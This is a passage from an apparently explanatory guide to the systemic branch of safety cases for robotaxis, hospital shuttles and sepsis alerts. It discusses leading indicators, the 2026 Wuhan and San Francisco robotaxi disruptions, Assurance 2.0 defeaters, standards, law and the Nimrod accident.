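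These figures assume that people decide independently. If everyone walked in pairs and each pair decided together, there would be a false alarm about one week in 14. The second column would also be too optimistic, because one person stepping out encourages others. Counting groups instead of individuals would correct much of the first error but not the second.

After a warning, the manager has another 200 people counted within three days. Two false readings in a row would be very rare, so a second high count justifies spending money on a marked crossing. If the share climbs steadily from 10% to 33% over a year, it passes 15% after about 11 weeks and 20% after about 22, so the crossing has to be ready within 11 weeks of the warning. If the share reaches 20% before the crossing is ready, shuttles stop using the road past the emergency entrance from the next morning.

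### Changes that reopen a claim

Some changes are too abrupt for a weekly count to catch in time, but the company knows about them in advance. It should reopen the affected claims before making each change.

| Change | What it can break | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new city | Assumptions about roads, weather, phone coverage and fire crews | Everything assumed about the surroundings, and a drill with local crews |
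| A doubled fleet | Anything that involves a queue or shared space | The queue calculation, and a load test at the new size |
| A retrained model | When and how often vehicles stop, and which errors coincide | Tests of the connected components, and every claim marked as affected |
| A new supplier | Habits of the old supplier that nobody wrote down | The connections between parts, and who may update them |
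| Reduced staffing | Response times | An unannounced drill with the smaller team, before the cut |

Gradual growth may not trigger such rules. A company that reopens its claims whenever the fleet grows by 25% in a month would never do so at 10% a month, although the fleet would double in a little over seven months. The company should instead compare the fleet's current size with its size when someone last checked the claim. Entrepreneur reports that Waymo's fleet has quintupled to nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, so a queue calculation from its early days would be of little use now.

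A claim can be reopened without rewriting the safety case. The notes beside component claims, such as "affects B1, B2", show which claims to check. Somebody then records the change, the reading or event that prompted it, the evidence they checked and the decision. One entry might read: "Step-out share 16%, recount 17%. Crossing due by 30 June. Claim B2 remains in force with a steward on duty; stop level unchanged." Burton and McDermid suggest that regulators could also track the number of software updates, operator interventions and such changes to a safety case.

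Regulators have begun to collect some of these quantities. California's new rules, finalised on 28 April 2026 according to Inside Global Tech, require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the department can also limit a fleet's size, location or speed, so it has a less drastic option than suspension at a stop level.

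### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At about 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis stuck on the roads (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 were stuck, including some in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. Local media said some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

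The police gave "system failure" as a preliminary cause without elaborating, and city transport officials promised to publish their findings. In July, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that China was authorising robotaxis again after a suspension of several months. But on 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or the repairs, although its cars had returned to some outer districts in August. Without a published cause, outsiders cannot tell which claim was false or whether anyone has made it true.

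A column in 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) claims, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as designed. FintecDaily quotes a passenger whom customer service had told about a network fault, which fits this unofficial explanation but does not confirm it.

If the column is right, tracking how many cars were offline at once might have helped. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, each loses its connection for one minute a day at a random time. An average of about 0.35 cars would be offline at any moment, so ten would almost never be offline together by coincidence. If that happened even once, it would point to a shared weakness, even if every car reconnected before a passenger noticed.

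That works only if the shared connection falters before it fails completely. A more reliable check would be to test one car on a closed stretch of ring road by cutting its connection and seeing where it stops. If it stops in the middle lane, every car that uses the same connection could do so at the same time. According to the column, a draft national standard would require cars to control themselves safely when communication or remote help fails, and this test could check that too. But if a fault in each car's own software stopped the fleet, neither the count nor the test would have revealed it.

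### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. In a letter summarised in Chang's (2026) *Executive Director's Report*, a memo to the county transportation authority's board, the mayor wrote that Waymo cars obstructed traffic despite advance coordination with the city, and that some needed towing after their batteries ran down. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* adds that the tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, so some removals took three to four hours.

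SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion." It also describes a disabled Waymo car with others lined up behind it instead of driving around it. Waymo later confirmed that some batteries had run out but did not say how many. The president of the city's Board of Supervisors called the cars one part of a "stew of bad things," and they were not the only cause of the gridlock.

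These accounts do not mention the surge in confirmation requests that Waymo blamed for its slow responses during the December blackout, so an indicator based on those requests might have looked normal all evening. But other signs were available. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the mayor wrote that the cars were struggling "even before the fireworks began".

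Traffic speed was another sign. SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) reports that at 9 p.m., 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, were moving at 10 mph or slower, which is Uber's measure of gridlock. Uber called this twice as bad as on a busy air-show Saturday the previous October, which suggests about 33% that day. A robotaxi company could stop sending empty cars into an area at 33% and start withdrawing cars already there at 50%. Uber competes with Waymo, and its 9 p.m. figure doesn't show how early traffic reached either level, but Waymo could calculate the same measure from its own cars.

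Battery charge also needs the right unit. A car with 10% of an 80 kWh battery left has 8 kWh, which is plenty for a short drive to the depot. If its computers and air conditioning draw 4 kW while it stands still, the same charge lasts two hours. Entrepreneur reports that some people were stuck behind Waymo cars for more than three hours. An indicator in hours of standing time would have shown the danger even if the percentage looked normal.

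*New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes rules that let emergency officials give companies two minutes to order their fleets out of an area. A company could meet that deadline and still have cars stuck there for hours, so it should also measure when the last car gets out.

### Systems that estimate their own risk

A weekly count is too slow to help when fog arrives in ten minutes. Some engineers therefore propose self-adapting systems, which estimate risk while running and change their behaviour. Burton and McDermid divide such a system into a managed system, which does the main job, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and its surroundings and restricts it when the risk is too high. In the shuttle, the managing system might reduce the top speed from 18 km/h to 10 km/h when camera and lidar readings conflict unusually often.

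Self-adaptation makes the safety case harder to write, because the system on the road may soon differ from the one testers approved. One solution is to allow only a few settings and test each of them, and the switches between them, in advance. The managing system may also conflict with a human operator. Burton and McDermid advise designing self-adaptation with particular care where a person supervises closely, since that person may not know which mode the system is in.

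A cautious response can also be dangerous when every vehicle in a fleet makes it at once. If smoke makes all six shuttles judge the risk too high, all six may stop in the fire lane. According to the unofficial account, something similar happened in Wuhan, where a stop meant to reduce risk left people in the middle of a fast road. A self-adapting fleet therefore needs a claim such as "when all six shuttles restrict themselves at once, none stops in the fire lane", and a test in which all six restrict themselves together.

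### What nobody thought to monitor

Burton and McDermid themselves raise the objection that if designers can specify the conditions in which such a system should adapt, they could have built the main system to handle those conditions. The remaining dangerous conditions are those nobody imagined, and a monitor cannot watch for those either.

They reply that the managing system can use a fundamentally different model and detect things that the managed system cannot. For example, disagreement between the camera and the lidar is a warning whether the cause is fog, glare or a plastic bag over a sensor. But they concede that systemic failures are hard to avoid this way, because the same people may leave the same thing out of both models.

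Monitoring effects helps more. A count, by street, of cars stopped in a traffic lane for over two minutes would have risen in San Francisco in December and again in July, even though the reported causes differed. It would have risen in Wuhan too. The objection also covers fewer events than companies sometimes suggest. Chang reports that in July 2026 the head of NHTSA described driverless cars' interference with emergency crews as a clear pattern and a "functional insufficiency", not a rare edge case.

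Monitoring effects works only if someone measures an effect of the unforeseen cause and that effect develops slowly enough for them to act. The July jam apparently built up over an evening. If 100 cars stop within a minute, the count can only speed up the rescue. Burton and McDermid likewise warn that simple monitoring may be too slow for a system with tipping points, and that people may recognise some leading indicators only after an accident.

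Staff can use the Good–Turing estimate to judge how likely the next event is to be of a kind nobody has recorded. The chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If a quarter's records contain 400 unplanned stops, and 12 causes appear only once, the chance that the next stop has a new cause is about 12/400, or 3%. A rise from 1% to 3% would be a reason to repeat the search for causes, even if no stop had harmed anyone.

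The estimate depends on how finely staff sort the causes, and it does not measure how much harm a new cause would do. It also assumes the next stop will occur in conditions like those of the past quarter, so it would not apply on the night of a blackout or a fireworks show. For those nights the company still needs controls that work whatever the cause, such as ground staff who can push a stopped shuttle out of the fire lane.

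## Judge the finished argument

The safety case for a shuttle service could fill several hundred pages, and whoever decides whether the service may open might have two days to read them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, expect evaluators to condense a long case into a short "sentencing statement" that explains why the system is safe, where people may use it and how. The author can help by opening the systemic branch with a single page that describes the system boundary and the causes the group kept and dropped. The page should then list each claim with its owner, the result that would prove it false, and any unresolved doubts.

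A reviewer should read that page before the evidence. Good test records are persuasive, and someone who has just read 50 of them may forget to ask whether the control room was inside the boundary.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-generated documents can now produce a safety case that looks coherent even though the people responsible for it do not understand it. They propose checking whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone.

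To test whether the transport manager understood the case after reading it, one might ask, "What happens if the fire alarm goes off while one of the two operators is at lunch?" The correct answer is that the last shuttle would leave the fire lane after six minutes, two minutes too late. A manager who replies that the shuttles always stop safely has not understood the case.

### Raise each doubt and settle it

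A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, its evidence or the step between them may be wrong. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and examining safety cases. The author or reviewer writes each doubt into the case as a separate claim, then looks for evidence for or against it. A case is finished only when somebody has refuted each doubt or accepted it as a residual risk. If the risk is too serious to accept, the engineers have to change the system.

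Assurance 2.0 also requires that the sub-claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. An argument step that relies on a hazard list therefore needs a side-claim that the list leaves out no serious hazard. A reviewer can then challenge that side-claim.

Suppose a reviewer at the hospital picks the claim that false alarms do not lead nurses to skip flagged patients who look well. Over three months, the sepsis alert flagged 120 patients who looked well. According to the ward's records, nurses examined 116 of them within 30 minutes, and the monthly share examined in time never fell below the 95% limit.

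*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater gives a reason the claim is false, an undermining defeater gives a reason the evidence is unreliable, and an undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

| Doubt | Kind | What the reviewer finds | Outcome |
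|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses still skip patients at night | Rebutting | All four missed patients were among the 30 flagged at night, so the night rate was 87% | Change the system |
| Nurses record an examination after a glance from the doorway | Undermining | The bedside monitor stored a new blood-pressure reading for all 116 | Refuted |
| An examination may not reveal early sepsis | Undercutting | Nurses examined all 12 patients who had sepsis, but called the doctor for only ten | Accepted as residual risk |
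| Winter will bring more than 60 alerts a month | Rebutting | The ward has no winter records | Open |

The night figure is worrying even though the four missed patients turned out to be healthy. The average hid the path to failure that the claim was meant to rule out. The hospital could send night-time alerts to the doctor's phone as well, and set a separate 95% limit for nights.

The third doubt leaves the claim about nurses intact but weakens the claim above it, that patients with sepsis get treatment in time. At this rate, examinations would miss about eight patients a year. The medical director might accept that for now because, without the alert, nobody would have examined any of the 12. The entry should name her, give her reason and set a date for reviewing the decision.

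The reviewer cannot sign yet because the fourth doubt is unresolved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a case is incomplete, and its top claim unsupported, until someone has dismissed or accepted every doubt. The hospital could wait for winter records, or approve the alert only until the end of October.

Bloomfield and Rushby would end this process only when the reviewer cannot conceive of any new information that would change the judgement. This demanding standard is reasonable for the charging controller's power limit, where the proof is short and has few assumptions. For a claim about a crowd or a ward, the reviewer may meet it simply through lack of imagination.

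### Estimate how many doubts the reviewers missed

Two reviewers can roughly estimate how many serious doubts they have missed. Suppose both read the same branch without conferring. One finds 12 serious doubts, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's doubts, so a fair guess is that the second found half of all the doubts. That gives about 20 in total. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain.

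This works only if the reviewers' misses are independent. Two engineers who have never worked a night shift will overlook the same things, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It would be better to pair an engineer with a night nurse.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a different method. The reviewers first checked the form of the argument and found problems such as undefined terms and an incomplete top claim. Two of them then took separate branches, listed the defeaters in every element and criticised each other's work. Dividing the branches lets reviewers examine more of the argument in the same time, but they can miss conflicts between branches, such as the one over the train doors.

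The reviewers also need a consistent way to record what they find. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, say that people describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard for documenting them. They propose a structured card for each defeater and tried the cards on two case studies from different domains. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers categories drawn from published safety cases, although these had not yet been tested with users. Reviewers could use the categories as prompts, but most existing safety cases concentrate on components, so categories based on them will cover systemic failure less thoroughly.

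### Do numbers for overall confidence help?

Bloomfield and Rushby separate two judgements that people often confuse: how safe the system is, and how confident we can be in that assessment. For example, "the operators fail to clear the lane in at most one alarm in 20" is a claim about safety, and adding "we are 95% confident of that" states our confidence in the claim. An assessor could also be 99% confident that a system is dangerous.

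A single confidence figure for the whole case is hard to justify when the case has many sub-claims. Suppose the top claim needs 40 sub-claims to be true and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 40 are true is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If they are not, the cautious method is to add the doubts, but 40 doubts of 5% total 200%, so this method guarantees no minimum confidence in the top claim. To guarantee 96%, the assessor would need 99.9% confidence in every sub-claim, and few people can tell 99% from 99.9% by judgement.

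The bigger problem for a systemic branch is that leaving out a weak claim raises the score. A case with nine claims about components at 99% each and one claim about the control room at 80% scores 73% when the figures are multiplied. Deleting the control-room claim raises the score to 91%, although the service is just as dangerous and the reviewer knows less about it.

Another approach is to count the eliminated doubts. The sepsis claim would score one out of four. Once the hospital has fixed the night shift, it would score three out of four if accepted risks count as settled. This avoids a false appearance of probability. But it gives trivial and fatal doubts equal weight, and it discourages authors from looking for more doubts, because finding a fifth would lower the score.

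*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) considers four things: the soundness of the logic, the estimated probabilities, how well the case withstands challenge, and the remaining risks. Numbers can still help a team decide which doubt to investigate first, since a ranking can be useful even if nobody believes the percentages.

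The confidence required depends on the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices it, and whether anyone could undo it. Running one shuttle for a month with staff beside it is easy to reverse. Sending an update to 300 shuttles overnight may not be, so it needs a stronger case even if both decisions rest on the same claims.

### Signs of a weak systemic branch

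A reviewer with little time can check for a few common weaknesses before reading anything in detail.

| Sign | A quick check |
|---|---|
| The causes come from a template | Replace "shuttle" with "lift" throughout. If the list still makes sense, nobody has studied the shuttle |
| All the evidence concerns components | Look for one test that involved two organisations or more than one vehicle |
| A claim has no real owner | Phone the named person and ask what they would change if the claim failed |
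| No result would refute the claim | Ask the owner to describe a drill that would make them withdraw it |
| The boundary excludes the problem | Take three incidents at similar services and see whether each would fall inside the boundary |
| The list of doubts is empty or easy | Ask which doubt took longest to settle, and what changed because of it |

The system boundary deserves the most review time, because a mistake there makes the rest of the argument look stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby name a boundary drawn too narrowly, around the equipment or the algorithm, as a cause of failure in complex systems. The safety case's author may have had a good reason for a narrow boundary, since a robotaxi company cannot control a city's dispatchers. The reviewer can still ask for the written assumption, such as "dispatchers can reach our control room within 30 seconds", and the name of someone who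 has tested it.

A reviewer who finds one bad sign should ask about it rather than automatically reject the argument. A new service may have no incident history, and a small company may legitimately have one person own every claim. If several signs appear together, the reviewer should probably send the branch back before spending a week on its statistics.

### What the standards cover

Meeting a standard can support a safety case, but the reviewer needs to know which systemic causes the standard addresses. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It would cover a computer failure in one shuttle, but not six shuttles that block a fire lane while their electronics are working properly.

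ISO 21448 goes further by covering hazards that arise without a fault and misuse that designers can foresee. Although it includes an example of STPA applied to a motorway driving system, Burton and McDermid find its perspective limited to technical performance. They add that the standard requires an argument that unknown triggering conditions are unlikely enough, but gives no guidance on how to set a numerical target.

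They were writing in January 2023, when some of the newer documents were still drafts. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their training data and monitoring after release. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of an automated driving system as a whole. UL 4600 is organised around the safety case and gives long lists of topics that an author must consider, but it does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk.

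### What the law covers

The UN's rules for lane-keeping systems require a car to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in, recognise the edge of its operational design domain and handle foreseeable misuse. A 2022 amendment allowed such cars to change lanes, which removes one part of the red X problem, but the car still has to recognise the sign. The newer UN rules for automated driving, announced in June 2026, add a safety case and checks on how the manufacturer manages safety.

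EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Burton and McDermid describe an approval process with a fixed set of scenarios and tests, an assessment of the safety concept, a check on the credibility of simulations, and in-service reporting. The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to vehicle-specific laws like this one.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to addressing organisational causes. It provides for licensing the companies that operate vehicles with no responsible driver on board, and it creates offences for withholding safety information or giving false information. Much of the detail depends on later regulations. An earlier British proposal, which Burton and McDermid describe, shows how a regulator could use data from the road. The regulator works with a manufacturer if its cars alone have too many accidents, but revises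 the rules if every make has the same problem, because the specification is then probably at fault.

US federal law has relied on manufacturers to certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards, with investigations and recalls if something goes wrong. States such as California add their own permits and reporting rules.

| Rule | Systemic causes it helps with | What the author still has to add |
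|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults that spread between parts of a vehicle | Harm that occurs when every part works |
| ISO 21448 | Sensor limits, confusing handovers, foreseeable misuse | Pressures on companies and regulators |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Gaps in training data, changes in data after release | Queues for operators, conflicts between organisations |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Interactions within the driving system and with its users | Effects of a large fleet on a city |
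| UL 4600 | Many kinds, if the author takes the prompts seriously | A decision about how much risk is acceptable |
| UN rules | Conflicts with traffic law, handovers, weak safety management | Local arrangements, such as a hospital's fire plan |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Causes that appear in its scenarios or in service reports | Causes that appear only when many vehicles meet |
| UK Act of 2024 | Remote operation without a clear owner, concealed safety information | Limits for a particular service |
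| US federal law | Defects that investigations and crash reports reveal | Most analysis before deployment |

The right-hand column shows the causes on which a rule gives little specific direction. A careful company could still address them while following the rule. The author should record the edition of every rule the case cites, since a claim of compliance does not cover requirements added later.

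The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, has tried to fill some of this gap. Its Safer Complex Systems Working Group (SCSWG) states on its web page that current standards and practices do not sufficiently address complex interactions and emergent behaviour. In February 2026 the group published *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems (v2.0)*, which describes techniques that can replace or supplement traditional ones throughout a system's life. The group builds partly on the same work as the Safer Complex Systems framework, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm either. The group is still revising the guidance, and SCSC lists a draft of version 2.3 with the papers for its June meeting.

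### How aviation differs

Aviation has a much firmer rule for the worst outcomes. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure of a civil aircraft, and engineers must show that no such failure is expected over the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby give a typical figure of less than one in a billion per flight hour. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours, so a rate of one in a billion would give 0.09 expected failures.

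For automated driving, Burton and McDermid mention an EU target of one hazardous event in ten million hours. At that rate, 4,000 cars that each drive 5,000 hours a year would have about two hazardous events a year. The figures are not directly comparable, because a hazardous event need not kill anyone. But the aviation rule about single faults suggests a useful claim for fleets, such as "no single event outside the company stops more than ten of its cars in traffic," which the San Francisco blackout would have refuted within hours.

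Even a strict rule depends on someone recognising the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check software against its requirements. They trace the accidents to the requirements themselves, or to the hazard analysis and organisations behind them. Their example is the 737 MAX, where Boeing's own staff did much of the checking on the regulator's behalf. If they are right, aviation's remaining problems are largely the kind that a systemic branch is supposed to cover.

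### The Nimrod and the case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review published in 2009, concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. He traced the danger to the combination of design decisions from three different decades: the original duct, an added air-conditioning unit, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment. The safety case was the best chance to find this danger, but he judged that the people who prepared it wasted that chance because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards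 were still open and about 30% were unclassified.

The rule that a finished case has no open doubts would have exposed those hazards if someone had counted them. It would have done less to counter the belief that the aircraft was safe, because people who hold that belief can "accept" a doubt as easily as they can leave it open. Each acceptance therefore needs a named person and a reason. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and more the work of the people who operate the system.

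In a 2011 paper, Leveson argued more generally that people whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that people write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

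One response is to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) acknowledge that the people judging a case are fallible and prone to the same bias, and they want sceptical debate to counter it. A team can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is dangerous. But an author who chooses the doubts can choose ones that are easy to answer, so the hospital should assign the counter-case to people who lose nothing if the launch is late, and perhaps to the night nurses who will have to work with the alert.

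Confirmation bias affects systemic claims more than claims about components. A bad brake fails its test whatever the tester hopes, but a control room with too few operators can pass an easy drill every three months, and normal operation will never reveal the shortage. Someone writing a systemic claim also has more freedom to choose the system boundary, the causes and what counts as a trial, so even an honest writer has more ways to be too optimistic.

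### Do safety cases work?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues find very little systematic research on the question. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviewees' reports of their own experience. Habli and colleagues call accounts of successful projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". Working on a safety case also takes time away from other activities, such as another fire drill.

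They reply that this is true of most safety activities, because accidents are rare, systems differ and companies seldom share data. No company is likely to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare the results. They think the better question is whether a safety case does more good than the alternatives, in which settings and by what mechanism. One possible mechanism is that writing the case helps engineers understand their system better. If so, a program that writes the case for them could remove that benefit, even if it produces a tidier document.

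A hospital could test that mechanism on a small scale by giving two similar groups the same design and the same number of days. One group would write a systemic branch, and the other would follow a conventional checklist. Both would then predict what happens in a dozen surprise drills. The results would show whether the first group had learned anything about the service by writing the claims, but not which method saves lives.

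The shortage of evidence is worse for a systemic branch, because few organisations have tried one and success means that a rare event did not happen. Critics who prefer detailed, prescriptive standards have a good argument for brakes and door sensors, where engineers know from decades of experience what to require, but their argument is weaker for systemic failure. No committee has written a standard for the combination of six shuttles, two operators and one hospital's fire plan, so somebody on the campus has to work out what could go wrong.
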